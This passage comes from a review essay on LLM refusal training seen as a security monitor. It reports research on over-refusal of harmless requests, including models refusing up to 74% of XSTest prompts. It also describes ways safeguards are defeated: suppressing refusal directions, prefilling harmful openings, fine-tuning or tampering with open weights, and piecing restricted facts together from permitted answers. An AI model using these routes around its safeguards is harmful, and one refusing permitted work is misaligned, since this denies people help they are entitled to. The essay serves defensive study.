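Here **h** is an activation, and the columns of Q are perpendicular directions of length 1 that together cover every direction on the list. Suppose an activation is (5, 3, 2) and the first refusal direction is (1, 0, 0). The projection leaves (0, 3, 2), so the model has to refuse using the last two numbers. If it then comes to depend on (1, 1, 0), that direction is added to the list, and the two directions together cover the first two numbers. The projection then leaves (0, 0, 2), with only the third number available for a new signal. Real activations have thousands of numbers, so removing ten directions leaves many others that could carry a new signal.

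A model could also satisfy this training by refusing everything. To prevent that, the method mixes in harmless requests, processes them without the projection, and penalises any departure from the original model's probabilities. The training set has 5,000 harmful requests and 4,700 harmless ones, including 200 that only look dangerous. Without the penalty, Gemma2-2B answered only 40.8% of harmless requests.

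The table shows the results for five models, with attack success averaged over the six attacks. The last two columns use 50 of XSTest's harmless requests.

| Model | Attack success, original | Attack success, retrained | XSTest answered, original | XSTest answered, retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B | 14.2% | 1.0% | 72% | 46% |
| Llama3-8B | 10.9% | 0.5% | 98% | 92% |
| Gemma2-2B | 40.9% | 1.1% | 98% | 88% |
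| Gemma2-9B | 47.5% | 4.6% | 100% | 76% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 28.5% | 1.1% | 94% | 96% |

Fail-closed alignment cut average attack success from about 28% to 1.6%. Three of the six attacks adapted their prompts to each retrained model, which makes the result more convincing than a test with fixed prompts. Four competing training methods averaged between 2.1% and 11.1%. The best of them was not statistically distinguishable from fail-closed alignment on attack success, but models trained with it answered only 77.6% of harmless requests, compared with 88.5% for fail-closed alignment.

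The 88.5% figure makes the results look somewhat better than they are, because it gives equal weight to XSTest and to ordinary requests that almost any model answers. On XSTest alone, the average fell from 92.4% to 79.6%. The models are also small and date from 2023 and 2024, although Coalson and Hong did test a newer one, IBM's Granite-4.1-8B. Attack success on that model fell from 46.0% to 1.9%, and it answered all 50 XSTest requests. They tested no reasoning models, which may refuse by a different mechanism.

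### Why redundancy is not isolation

There is good evidence that the retrained Llama3-8B has several ways of refusing. Removing all ten directions found during training raised the success rate of direct harmful requests only from 0% to 1%. Coalson and Hong also trained a comparison model, removing only the latest direction in each round. That model also learned several refusal directions, but removing all of them raised the success rate to 97%. The attacks weakened the retrained model's refusal directions, but no attack suppressed every active one.

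Having several refusal directions does not isolate them from the prompt. Erlingsson and Schneider's monitor was safe because the program could not reach its variables. If the program could reach them, keeping ten copies would make corruption harder but not impossible. The refusal directions are like those copies, since they all lie in the same activations and a prompt can affect all of them at once. The attacks weakened each of the first five directions by 10% to 58%.

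A test of redundancy also covers only the mechanisms that researchers have found. When Coalson and Hong ran a fresh search on the fully retrained Llama3-8B, they found another single direction whose removal raised attack success to 17.0%, so the ten known directions did not account for everything the model depended on to refuse. Attack success was still far below the original model's 93.0%, and the same search reached only 1.5% or less on three other retrained models. The last five of the ten known directions were barely active. Coalson and Hong suspect that the later rounds taught the model to refuse in some way that a search for directions cannot detect.

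The protection also weakened when the attacker could control more than the prompt. Attacks of this kind on the retrained Llama3-8B succeeded more than 83% of the time, though the same model had the lowest figure in the table. The average over all five models fell from 49.6% to 21.7%. Repeated attempts also helped attackers. With up to 7,200 attempts per request, they succeeded on 14% of requests to the retrained Llama2-7B, down from 98% for the original.

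"Fail-closed" therefore seems too strong a name. Extra signals make it less likely that all of them fail together, but these models still answer by default if that happens.

### How the wording of refusals matters

In *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training*, Labunets (2026) offers a simple explanation for why refusal depends so heavily on one direction. Many example refusals begin with the same words, such as "I'm sorry". Each example pushes the model's activations towards producing that opening, so thousands of examples about quite different dangers push in much the same direction.

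Labunets measures this concentration with stable rank, which is roughly the number of directions that matter in a set of vectors. For the opening words themselves, it is easy to calculate:

stable rank = 1 / (share of examples with the most common opening)

The stable rank is 1 if every refusal begins with the same word, and 16 if 16 openings are equally common. In OLMo-2-1B, a small open model, the activation changes associated with refusal had a stable rank of only about 1 to 3 across 60 harmful prompts.

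To test whether variety helps, Labunets trained copies of the model to refuse 40 harmless chemistry questions. Each copy's refusals used 1, 4, 8, 12 or 16 different opening words. Labunets compared the copies at the point where each first refused at least 60% of the time. More varied openings generally led to a higher stable rank, and removing a single direction reduced refusal by less.

Developers could easily vary the wording of refusals, but the evidence comes from one model with a billion parameters and a very small training set. Labunets did not test removing several directions at once, and considers varied refusals unlikely to be a complete defence.

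### Customers who train the model further

Providers can screen a customer's training data for harmful material, but harmless data also weakens refusal. Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Routing Breaks*, fine-tuned two models on 100 ordinary instruction-following examples that contained no harmful requests or refusals. They also tested versions that had first received extra safety training and refused every harmful request on the benchmark.

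The table gives the share of harmful requests each model answered. LoRA is a common fine-tuning method that leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of additional ones.

| Model | Before | 100 examples, all weights | 100 examples, LoRA | 5,000 examples, LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, as released | 6.2% | 75.4% | 2.4% | 44.8% |
| with 256 safety examples | 0% | 85.7% | 24.5% | 58.8% |
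| with about 10,000 safety examples | 0% | 59.6% | 11.0% | 31.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, as released | 7.3% | 63.6% | 4.5% | 9.1% |
| with 256 safety examples | 0% | 72.4% | 0.1% | 21.2% |
| with about 10,000 safety examples | 0% | 67.5% | 2.5% | 16.7% |

Extra safety training gave little protection when the fine-tuning changed all the weights. LoRA did much better with few examples, but its advantage shrank as the number grew. A second harmless dataset gave similar results. Even when Guo and colleagues chose the 100 examples that conflicted least with safety training, the Llama models answered more than half of the harmful requests.

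The models kept more of their general ability than of their refusals, though the loss of ability was sometimes large. After training on 100 examples, Llama's score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, fell from 68.6% to 55.0%, while Qwen's fell by less than five points. After training on 5,000 examples with all weights updated, Llama scored 28.0%, close to the 25% expected from guessing, so it would be a poor source of restricted knowledge even if it no longer refused.

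Guo and colleagues argue that fine-tuning leaves the recognition of harm in place but breaks its connection to refusal in the last layers. They measured how sensitive the probability of a refusal was to small changes in the weights. After fine-tuning, this sensitivity rose 11.2-fold in part of the final layer, while the equivalent sensitivity for answers to science questions rose 1.2-fold. The tendency to refuse still grew through the later layers, but the tendency to comply now grew more.

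In a further test, copying the final layer's activation from the model before fine-tuning into the fine-tuned model restored 96.9% of the original preference for refusing. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the final activation almost directly determines the next word. Copying it would transfer most of the old behaviour wherever the damage had occurred.

The ease of repair is better evidence that the model still recognizes harmful requests after fine-tuning. Ten safety examples were enough to bring the share of harmful requests answered back to 0% after fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples, and 50 were enough after fine-tuning on 5,000. A provider can therefore test each customer's model and retrain it before putting it into service. A provider can also change the fine-tuning process itself. *RefusalGuard* (2026) proposes a way to do this that is meant to preserve the internal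 signals behind refusal, and tests it by fine-tuning on ten harmful examples. That is a reasonable test of whether a small amount of harmful training breaks refusal, but a customer could upload far more than ten examples.

### People who hold the weights

Anyone who runs an open-weight model on their own hardware can skip any repair, so the protection has to be in the weights before release and survive whatever happens afterwards. In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested 21 open-weight models against nine kinds of tampering. Some were base models without refusal training, and five were versions of Llama-3-8B with special defences. For each combination of model and tampering method, the team tried 40 configurations and kept the most harmful one that lowered the model's score on a knowledge test by no more than 10%.

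Each answer to a harmful request received a harmfulness score from 0 to 1, based on whether the model complied and how specific and convincing the answer was. Every one of the 21 models reached at least 0.74 under some form of tampering. Undefended models with 7 to 8 billion parameters reached 0.86 to 0.90. Larger models were no more resistant in a smaller set of tests, where Qwen3-32B reached 0.86 and Llama-3-70B reached 0.93. Harmless fine-tuning did less damage than malicious tampering. On Llama-3-8B, the average score was 0.35 after harmless fine-tuning and 0.85 after malicious tampering.

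The limit on lost ability makes these results more meaningful because it excludes models that would comply with almost any request but be much less able to help. Without the limit, one configuration raised Qwen3-8B's harmfulness score but cut its accuracy on the knowledge test from 59% to 18%.

Developers have tried to build resistance to tampering into the weights. The best-known early attempt is TAR, which Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, applied both to refusal and to the restriction of hazardous knowledge. It starts from a model that already has a safeguard. The method then simulates a fine-tuning attack on the model, measures how well the safeguard works afterwards, and adjusts the weights from before the attack so that the next attack will do less damage. In simplified form, it minimises

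λ₁ · E[ L_safe(attack(θ)) ] + λ₂ · L_keep(θ)

where θ is the model's weights and attack(θ) is the weights after a simulated attack. L_safe is high when the safeguard has failed, L_keep is high when the model has lost ordinary abilities, and E is an average over different attacks. The two values of λ set the balance. The choice of L_safe proved important. With one version, the model learned to obstruct only the first few steps of an attack, after which the attacker quickly recovered.

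Tamirisa and colleagues tested TAR against up to 26 attacks and reported that it withstood hundreds of steps of fine-tuning. They assumed an attacker with a limited budget, such as 500 steps, because someone with vastly more computing power could train an unrestricted model instead. The assumption is sensible, but it changes the goal from making the safeguard tamperproof to raising the attacker's work factor.

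Later tests were less favourable. Hossain and colleagues found that the released TAR model reduced the worst-case harmfulness score by 0.12, more than most other defences did. But it scored about 0.18 on the knowledge test, compared with 0.45 for the undefended model. Poor formatting of answers explained 0.08 of the loss, and wrong answers explained the rest. The team also applied seven defences, including TAR, to three models. Most made little difference under full-strength attacks. After the team tuned their settings, TAR and another defence, Booster, worked better against a deliberately weakened attack. On Qwen3-8B, Booster cut the harmfulness score under this attack from 0.56 to 0.07.

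Defences tend to look stronger in their developers' own tests. Hossain and colleagues cite a 2025 review by Stephen Casper and others, which found that developers often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of fine-tuning steps, while in other teams' tests the best defences lasted several hundred. Several hundred steps is a short training run, and an attacker who wants to remove refusal has to complete it only once. Models that never learned the material may last longer. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) reports that models trained on filtered data withstood more adversarial fine-tuning than earlier studies had tried. In 2025, *The Safety Gap Toolkit* found no sign in public documents that developers of open-weight models were thoroughly testing what their models could do with the safeguards removed.

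## Whether every route to the knowledge is checked

A monitor's designer must know what counts as an access before the monitor can check every one. In a file system, the access is opening a file. Once the kernel has allowed that, the program can usually read the whole file without another full check, because the permission covers only that file.

Nothing inside a language model marks the moment when an answer starts to draw on restricted knowledge. An answer of 300 tokens takes 300 passes through the same weights, whether the subject is a pathogen or a recipe, and a single token rarely reveals much. Software outside the model can inspect the tokens as they come out.

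A designer could still define access as the arrival of the request, the choice of each token, the finished answer, or everything one person learns from many answers. Refusal training doesn't explicitly specify any of these, but measurements suggest that the check it produces applies mostly to the beginning of the answer. This resembles checking permission once, when a program opens a file, except that the opening words of an answer don't determine what comes later.

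### How far into an answer safety training reaches

The best-known measurements come from Qi, Panda and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*. The work first appeared in June 2024 and its models are now history, but much of the later research starts from it. The team took 330 harmful requests, each with a harmful answer already written out. At every token of that answer, they compared the next-token probabilities of a safety-trained chat model with those of the base model it was made from:

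difference at token *k* = KL( π_chat(· | *x*, *y*₁ … *y*ₖ₋₁) ‖ π_base(· | *x*, *y*₁ … *y*ₖ₋₁) )

Here *x* is the request and *y*₁ … *y*ₖ₋₁ is the answer up to that point. In both Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B, the difference was much larger over the first few tokens than later. Well into a harmful answer, the chat model's predictions were close to those of a model with no safety training.

A model like this can still do well on ordinary safety tests. The probability of a harmful answer *h* is a product:

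π(*h* | *x*) = π(*h*₁ | *x*) × π(*h*₂, *h*₃ … | *x*, *h*₁)

If training pushes the first factor close to zero, the product is also close to zero, even if the second factor is still 1. A few words of refusal are also enough to steer the rest of the answer. The base version of Llama-2 gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the requests, but to only 2.1% when its answers began with "I apologize, but I cannot", presumably because text that starts with an apology rarely goes on to provide what was refused.

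The weakness appears when the model continues a harmful answer that has already been started. The Llama-2 chat model refused nearly all the requests when it started the answer itself. Given the first five tokens of a harmful answer, it went on to produce harmful content 42.1% of the time, and given the first 40 tokens, it did so 57.0% of the time.

Qi and colleagues tried to fix this with "safety recovery examples", each containing a harmful request, the first part of a harmful answer and then a refusal. They trained the chat model on 256 of these, varying the length of the harmful part from 0 to 100 tokens, and mixed in ordinary requests to preserve its usual behaviour. The two figures fell to 2.8% and 4.5%, with little change in general ability. On the same benchmark, the success rates of two other published attacks fell from 54.9% to 11.3% and from 36.5% to 18.4%. This is a large improvement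 for so little data, but one attack still works on almost a fifth of requests, which is a serious gap.

### Why training stops at the first few tokens

Qi and colleagues' explanation is that models rarely see answers in training that begin with harmful instructions and then refuse. People who write example answers don't write them that way. Reinforcement learning scores the model's own answers, and a model that has learned to open with a refusal almost never produces a harmful opening to learn from.

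Young (2026), in *Why Is RLHF Alignment Shallow?*, turned a similar idea into a theorem. Let *h*ₜ be the expected harmfulness of the finished answer, given its first *t* tokens. The training signal at token *t* depends on how much the choice of that token changes *h*ₜ. Suppose that an answer beginning "Sorry" is always harmless and one beginning "Sure" is always harmful. Then the first token sets *h* to 0 or 1, and no later token can change it. Young proves that tokens beyond this point, the "harm horizon", contribute nothing to the gradient, which training uses to adjust the weights.

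Young concludes that standard training objectives cannot produce deep alignment, however well developers optimise them. This seems too strong, because the theorem applies only where the early tokens determine whether an answer is harmful, and real answers can turn harmful late. The model also uses the same weights at every token position, so what it learns at the start of an answer may carry over to the rest. The theorem still explains why deep alignment is unlikely to appear unless developers train for it.

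Young's remedy is a penalty for failing to turn back towards a refusal partway through an answer. Beyond the horizon, its effect has an exact form:

P(turn back) = σ( logit(*p*₀) + β )

where *p*₀ is the base model's chance of turning back at that token, β is the strength of the penalty there, logit converts a probability into log-odds and σ converts it back. If *p*₀ is 1% and β is 5, the chance rises to 60%. If the penalty fades by 2% per token, β is only about 0.68 by the hundredth token and the chance is about 2%. A developer therefore has to decide how deep the protection should go, and deeper protection moves the model further from its original behaviour.

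### Deeper safety training in 2026

In *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through the Lens of Incomplete Safety Learning*, Bach, Nguyen and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 shows the same early-token pattern that Qi and colleagues measured in two other models. Its difference from the base model fell from about 1.8 at the start of an answer to about 0.5 later. They trained models to suppress tokens that the base model still favours more than the safety-trained model does. On Llama-2, this cut the success rate of harmful openings from 23.0% to 0.5%. Recovery examples performed about as well on this test, cutting the rate to 0.8%.

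Even the order of training examples makes a difference. Kumar, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment*, took three models without their original safeguards and compared ordinary preference training with training that moves from easy examples to hard ones. The ordered training reduced harmful answers on unfamiliar benchmarks by 13.6 percentage points and the success rate of five attacks by 16.5 points. Its effect extended beyond the first few tokens of an answer.

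Other methods have the model reason or assess the request before it answers. *SAVeR$^2$* (2026) reports that its model's predictions differ greatly from the base model's throughout responses to harmful requests, but only slightly on general ones. *ShallowDefend* (2026), a defence for conversations with several turns, has the model write an assessment and then a decision. Safety training changes the assessment most, and its effect gradually vanishes after the decision. Considering the request first gives the model more room to judge it, but the answer still depends on a decision made beforehand. As Qi and colleagues point out, a large difference from the base model shows that training changed the model's predictions, but not that it made them safer.

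Reasoning may add less checking than it appears to. In *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026) trained a simple classifier on the activations at the first token of reasoning in four open reasoning models of up to about 20 billion parameters. Given one request that the model went on to refuse and one that it went on to answer, the classifier correctly identified which was which 84% to 95% of the time.

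An early decision could just mean that the request was easy, so the team also tested whether later reasoning changed the outcome, and found that it rarely did. When they kept the first fifth of the reasoning and generated the rest several times, the final answers usually agreed on whether to refuse. The written reasoning switched between refusing and complying in 15% to 34% of cases, but 71% to 92% of those switches had no statistically significant effect on the outcome. Turning reasoning on made each model better at either refusing harmful requests or answering harmless ones, but not both.

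Most existing defences also reduced successful attacks but made models refuse more harmless requests. For Qwen3-8B on deliberately difficult requests, the defence that reduced attack success the most lowered it from 86.9% to 30.9% but raised over-refusal from 6.0% to 44.6%. Larger models may behave differently.

Opening with a refusal also doesn't guarantee that a model will refuse completely. In *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing*, Tian, Li and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a coding model on harmful examples and then gave it 110 harmful requests. For 32 of them, the model had at least a 90% chance of opening with a refusal, but in 22 of those cases it began by refusing and then supplied harmful content. Qi and colleagues had found that limiting how much harmful fine-tuning could change a model's output, mainly in the first five tokens, kept harmful answers at 4.6%, compared with 88.9% without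 the limit. Tian and colleagues protected the first token and also trained on complete refusals, which worked better than either measure alone in all 15 comparisons. Averaged over those comparisons, attack success was 72 percentage points lower than with no defence, and the models refused only 2.7% of XSTest's harmless requests.

Developers can clearly extend safety training further into an answer, at least in small models. It is less clear whether they can make it hold everywhere, and *Beyond Safe Data* (2026) still calls genuinely deep alignment an open challenge. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) found that a model's internal signal of harm grows clearer as a harmful answer gets longer. Software reads this signal by inserting the marker that normally opens the model's turn and measuring the activations there. The finding suggests checking again partway through an answer, although software would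 run that check during serving, separately from the model's own choice of words.

### Coverage depends on generalisation

A reviewer can check whether a kernel controls every attempt to open a file by tracing the paths through its code and looking for one that skips the check. Refusal training provides no such list of paths, so whether refusals cover every route to the knowledge depends on how well the model generalises from its training examples.

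*Reducing the Scope of Language Models* (Yunis, Huo and colleagues, 2026) tested this kind of generalisation by trying to confine models to chosen tasks. The policy was to refuse all other tasks, which is the fail-safe default that Saltzer and Schroeder recommended. The prohibited tasks were harmless, so the experiment is a fairly clean test of whether a rule extends to new requests.

In the main comparison, the team trained Mistral-7B, a model from 2023, to accept six kinds of language task, such as summarising articles, and to reject mathematics and programming. They then tested it on kinds of request that had appeared in neither group, such as general requests for things like recipes. A second experiment swapped the permitted and prohibited groups. The methods were:

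- a system prompt that names the permitted tasks;
- supervised fine-tuning on correct answers and refusals;
- direct preference optimisation on pairs of the two;
- circuit breakers, which push the activations for prohibited requests away from their usual values, so that the model can no longer answer normally;
- fine-tuning followed by circuit breakers;
- an activation probe, a small classifier that decides from the model's activations whether to let it answer.

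The table gives the share of requests refused. An ideal method would score 0% in the first column and 100% in the others.

| Method | Permitted | Prohibited, familiar | Prohibited, unfamiliar | Unfamiliar, second experiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt | 10% | 70% | 42% | 28% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 1% | 95% | 28% | 52% |
| Direct preference optimisation | 1% | 100% | 54% | 78% |
| Circuit breakers | 10% | 100% | 79% | 96% |
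| Fine-tuning, then circuit breakers | 7% | 100% | 54% | 64% |
| Activation probe | 19% | 100% | 91% | 93% |

The model trained with supervised fine-tuning looked almost perfect on familiar requests but let through 72% of unfamiliar ones. It had learned to refuse the training examples and requests like them, and it still answered other requests by default, even though the policy was to deny them. A developer who tested only familiar kinds of request would have missed this failure.

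Fine-tuning did much better when the training data covered more kinds of prohibited task, and Yunis and colleagues recommend starting with fine-tuning or a probe where varied examples are available. Circuit breakers coped better with little variety but were difficult to tune. Results varied widely around the averages, with standard deviations of up to 23 percentage points in the main test on unfamiliar requests. Fine-tuning and preference optimisation changed activations mainly near the end of the text, while circuit breakers changed them throughout, which fits the research on shallow training.

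### Harmful and harmless requests on the same topic

Separating two requests about the same subject is harder than separating recipes from summaries. López-Ávila, García-Ferrero and colleagues studied this in *Safety for Whom?* (September 2026) with a policy on politics. The model had to refuse requests for propaganda or targeted persuasion but still answer factual questions, even about the same election. An ideal model would always refuse prohibited requests and never refuse permitted ones. A trained model's probability of refusal changes more gradually between the two, so it can also refuse permitted requests that are similar to prohibited ones.

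The training data also had gaps. The team produced example refusals by instructing the model to refuse, then used a separate classifier to confirm that it had. A single attempt produced no usable refusal for 19.88% of the harmful prompts. Dropping those prompts might have removed the hardest cases. Repeated attempts with stronger instructions reduced the share without a usable refusal to 0.20%.

With the fuller data, Qwen3-8B refused 84.75% of the prohibited political requests, up from 9.47%. Unsafe answers on three broader benchmarks fell from 26.26% to 0.14%, although the model had trained only on political requests. But it also refused 74% of XSTest's harmless requests, up from 2%. It had apparently learned to refuse almost anything that looked dangerous, so its safety score is weak evidence that it had learned the policy.

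In a separate comparison, López-Ávila and colleagues added harmless requests written as close counterparts to harmful ones, then tested the resulting model on 1,539 new requests of each kind. It wrongly refused 4.16% of the harmless requests, down from 32.94%, and refused 87.72% of the harmful ones, down from 91.88%. That is about 443 fewer harmless requests refused and about 64 more harmful ones let through. This is probably a good trade-off for a civics tutor, but a developer might well prefer the mistaken refusals when the subject is hazardous biology.

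The study covers one topic and mostly one model, so these rates may not carry over to other subjects. They also depend heavily on which harmless requests the testers choose. For example, Ri and colleagues measured an over-refusal rate of 44.6% for Qwen3-8B with ThinkSafe, while ThinkSafe's developers reported a refusal rate of only 1.2% on XSTest.

### Permitted answers that add up

Even a model that judged every request correctly could release restricted knowledge a piece at a time. Suppose a company's assistant may give the average salary of any group of four or more people, but never one person's salary. An employee asks for the average in a team of five and learns that it is £52,000. The employee then asks for the average among the four who have worked there for over a year, which is £49,000. Dana is the only recent arrival, so her salary is

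5 × £52,000 − 4 × £49,000 = £260,000 − £196,000 = £64,000

Both answers followed the rule. Raising the minimum group size would not help much, because the same subtraction works with groups of 50 and 49. Rounding each average to the nearest £1,000 would help a little, because the employee could then place Dana's salary only between £59,500 and £68,500. Averages over other groups could still narrow that range.

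Ordinary access control has this problem too, because a monitor that considers each query alone would also allow both averages. The usual improvement is to record what each person has received and refuse any query that would complete the calculation. The monitor would then refuse whichever average the employee requests second. The record also has to cover people who share their answers, or one person with two accounts.

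A language model is poorly suited to keeping such a record. Within one conversation, both questions are in its context, so it might connect them. A new conversation normally starts without the earlier answers, unless the provider's software supplies them. Payroll software can calculate which sets of averages reveal a salary, but nobody has an equivalent calculation for hazardous biology, where a person may combine the model's answers with textbooks and existing expertise. Formal results on composed outputs also limit what any judge of text can guarantee.

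Most published refusal rates do not measure this risk. López-Ávila and colleagues tested each request in a single turn, and Ri and colleagues say they did not test multi-turn conversations. A model could refuse every prohibited request in such tests and still give Dana's colleague both averages.

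## Whether refusal can be verified

A refusal rate measures a model's behavior only on the requests that testers tried. Anderson's third requirement is that a reference monitor be small enough to verify, and verification would cover untested requests too. The best-known software that comes close to meeting this requirement is seL4, a kernel that researchers proved correct in 2009.

### What the seL4 proofs establish

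seL4 is a microkernel. It does only the jobs that need full control of the machine, such as dividing up memory and passing messages between programs, and leaves everything else to ordinary programs that run on top of it. This keeps it small. Trustworthy Systems, the research group that developed it, counted 8,700 lines of C and 600 lines of assembly code. The original proof covered 7,500 of the lines of C.

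The team wrote a mathematical specification of how the kernel should behave, then proved that the C code does nothing outside that specification. They wrote the proof by hand, and a program called a proof assistant checked every step. The proof runs to 200,000 lines, or about 27 for each line of verified code. The project took about 25 person-years, including the design, the documentation and much new research.

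A kernel can follow its specification exactly and still leak data if the specification allows the leak. Klein, Andronick and colleagues, in *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel*, therefore added proofs about access control and the flow of information. The seL4 project now lists integrity, availability and confidentiality among the kernel's proved properties. Confidentiality is the closest to what a provider would want for restricted knowledge. In simplified form:

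if *s*₁ and *s*₂ differ only in data that program *A* may not learn, then *A* observes the same thing in both

where *s*₁ and *s*₂ are two possible states of the machine. If *A* sees the same thing whatever the secret is, *A* cannot learn the secret from what it sees.

These proofs rest on assumptions. *seL4*, the developers' summary of the original result, assumed that the compiler, assembly code, hardware and boot code were correct. For some configurations, a later proof removed the need to assume a correct compiler by showing that the compiled program matches the C code. seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* still assumes that the hardware works as the formal model predicts and that nobody has tampered with it. The security guarantees also depend on how an administrator sets up the system. For example, integrity does not hold between two components that have write access to each other.

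The project reports no functional correctness defects in the verified code, now about 10,000 lines, in more than 15 years of testing and use. In that time, it found small defects in every kind of unverified code in the kernel, including the boot code and the assumptions about hardware. This is the developers' own record, but outside testers got similar results with CompCert, a C compiler that also has a correctness proof. They tested it for about six years of processor time and found none of the middle-stage errors they had found in every other compiler they tested.

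This kind of assurance has been slow to produce. Proofcraft (2026), a company that works on the proofs, finished proving functional correctness for 64-bit Arm processors in 2024, integrity in 2025 and confidentiality only in August 2026.

### Weights in place of code

An engineer can find and read the lines of seL4 that check a permission. Anyone can download an open model with eight billion parameters and look at every one, but there is no known way to tell from them which requests the model will refuse.

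The program that runs a model is ordinary code, and someone could verify it, but the proof would establish only that the computer multiplies and adds the weights correctly. Whether the model refuses depends on the values of the weights. This is a little like having a verified kernel with a permission table of eight billion entries, none of them labelled with a user or a file.

Proofs about programs also depend on dividing the program into parts. A verifier can prove that each function preserves certain facts, then combine these results into a proof about the whole program. Refusal can't be divided this way, because every layer of a model can change the activations that carry the refusal signal.

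The most serious obstacle is probably the specification. The confidentiality theorem requires a boundary between the data a program may learn and the data it may not, which is easy to define for a payroll record in a separate database. For knowledge in the weights, the equivalent proof would show that an unauthorised user gets the same answers from two models that differ only in the restricted knowledge. A developer could train a second model without the restricted material, but the two would also differ in many harmless ways, so requiring identical answers would be much too strict. A proof would therefore need some other exact statement of what the model must withhold.

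### What a run of clean tests shows

Developers therefore rely on testing. Suppose a developer draws 10,000 restricted requests at random from a large collection, and the model refuses them all. If its true failure rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* independent tests is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The usual 95% bound is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*

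For 10,000 tests, the bound is about 0.03%. If the true failure rate were higher, that many tests would have produced at least one failure more than 95% of the time.

This is useful evidence, but a failure rate of 0.03% could still matter on a large service. At that rate, a model that received a million restricted requests a day would answer about 300 of them. Lowering the bound to one in a million would take about three million tests without a failure.

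Small failure rates also add up when someone keeps trying. If each independent attempt has a 0.1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 1,000 attempts is

1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

The table combines the two calculations. The last column assumes that the true failure rate equals the bound, which is the highest rate reasonably consistent with the test results.

| Tests, all refused | Upper bound on failure rate | Chance of a failure in 1,000 further attempts |
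|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.95% | Almost 100% |
| 1,000 | 0.30% | 95% |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 26% |
| 100,000 | 0.003% | 3% |

Both calculations assume independent attempts, but real attempts often aren't independent. In Larsen's tests, most requests got the same label all 20 times. Repeating one of those word for word would rarely help an attacker, but a few tries might be enough for a request whose label varied. The bound also depends on the labeller. If an automated judge always misses a certain kind of disclosure, testing more answers with that judge will not bound how often that kind occurs.

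The bound's biggest limitation is that it applies only to requests like those in the test. Let *D*(*x*) be the share of request *x* in the collection and *f*(*x*) the chance that the model wrongly answers it. Testing estimates the average:

average failure rate = Σ *D*(*x*) × *f*(*x*)

An adversary seeking restricted knowledge looks for requests with a high *f*(*x*), however rare they are in the collection, rather than drawing them at random from *D*. Suppose the model always answers one kind of request, which makes up one in 100,000 of the collection. The average failure rate is then 0.001%, well below the bound, and 10,000 random tests have about a 90% chance of missing the problem. But anyone who finds that kind of request can succeed every time, so the bound gives no protection against them even though it is correct.

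Testers should search for such requests themselves instead of sampling. Finding one proves that a hole exists, but an unsuccessful search, as with Anderson's tiger teams, does not yield a failure rate, because nobody knows how the testers' search compares with the next attacker's.

### What certified defences certify

A certified defence comes with a proof that it will withstand every attack of a specified kind. *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (2023) introduced erase-and-check, the first certified defence against adversarial prompts to language models. It dates from an earlier generation of models, but it shows what such a guarantee covers.

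Erase-and-check uses a safety filter, which labels a prompt as harmful or safe. The attacker adds tokens to a harmful prompt so that the filter labels it safe. In the simplest case, the attacker may add up to 20 tokens at the end. The defence runs the filter on the whole prompt, then on the prompt with its last token erased, then its last two, and so on up to 20. If the filter labels any of these 21 versions harmful, the defence rejects the prompt.

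If the attacker added 20 tokens or fewer, one of the versions is the original harmful prompt, so the defence is guaranteed to reject the attack if the filter recognises that prompt as harmful. With a filter based on Llama 2, this guarantee held for 92% of the harmful prompts tested, and the defence correctly labelled 97% of safe prompts.

The certificate therefore guarantees that a filter will not change its label for a particular harmful prompt when someone adds a limited number of tokens. The 92% is the filter's success rate on the original prompts, and the certificate adds nothing for the other 8%. It also doesn't cover rewordings of the same request or the text the model produces. Even this guarantee doesn't apply to refusal training, because the filter is separate from the model's own choice of words.

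The number of checks grows quickly as the guarantee covers more kinds of attack. For a 100-token prompt, guarding against 20 tokens added at the end requires checking 20 erased versions. Guarding against one block of up to 20 tokens anywhere in the prompt requires 1,810. If the attacker can scatter the added tokens, guarding against just three requires 166,750. Each extra check can also reject a harmless prompt. If the filter had a 1% false alarm rate and its errors were independent, 21 checks would reject 19% of safe prompts. The actual figure is 3%, which suggests that the errors mostly occur together.

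### What an interpretability audit can support

In an interpretability audit, researchers look for the mechanism behind a model's refusals and test it by changing the model's activations. This can reveal weaknesses that refusal rates don't measure, such as heavy dependence on a single refusal direction. A developer could use such a finding to choose between two models with the same refusal rate.

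An audit is much weaker evidence that a model has no other weaknesses. Coalson and Hong's new search of their retrained Llama3-8B found one more refusal direction but could not establish that it was the last. An audit limited to OLMo-3's representation of moral content would have missed most of what influences that model's refusals.

The seL4 proofs cover every behaviour of the verified code, including behaviour its developers never thought of, whereas an audit covers only the mechanisms researchers looked for, on the prompts they used. An audit can support a claim such as "Removing this direction does not disable refusal on these requests", and it can help testers decide where to search.

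### Safety cases built on measured effort

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) accepts many kinds of evidence, including formal proofs and expert judgement where data are incomplete. A developer can therefore make a safety case for a model without proving that it always refuses.

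*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) starts from how long testers take to find holes in an AI assistant's safeguards. It then uses this time in an "uplift model", which estimates how much risk the assistant adds:

1. Estimate the risk without the assistant, from the time it takes to cause the harm and how many novices would spend that long.
2. Estimate the risk with the assistant, using the testers' results to work out how much the safeguards reduce it.
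3. Subtract the first estimate from the second.

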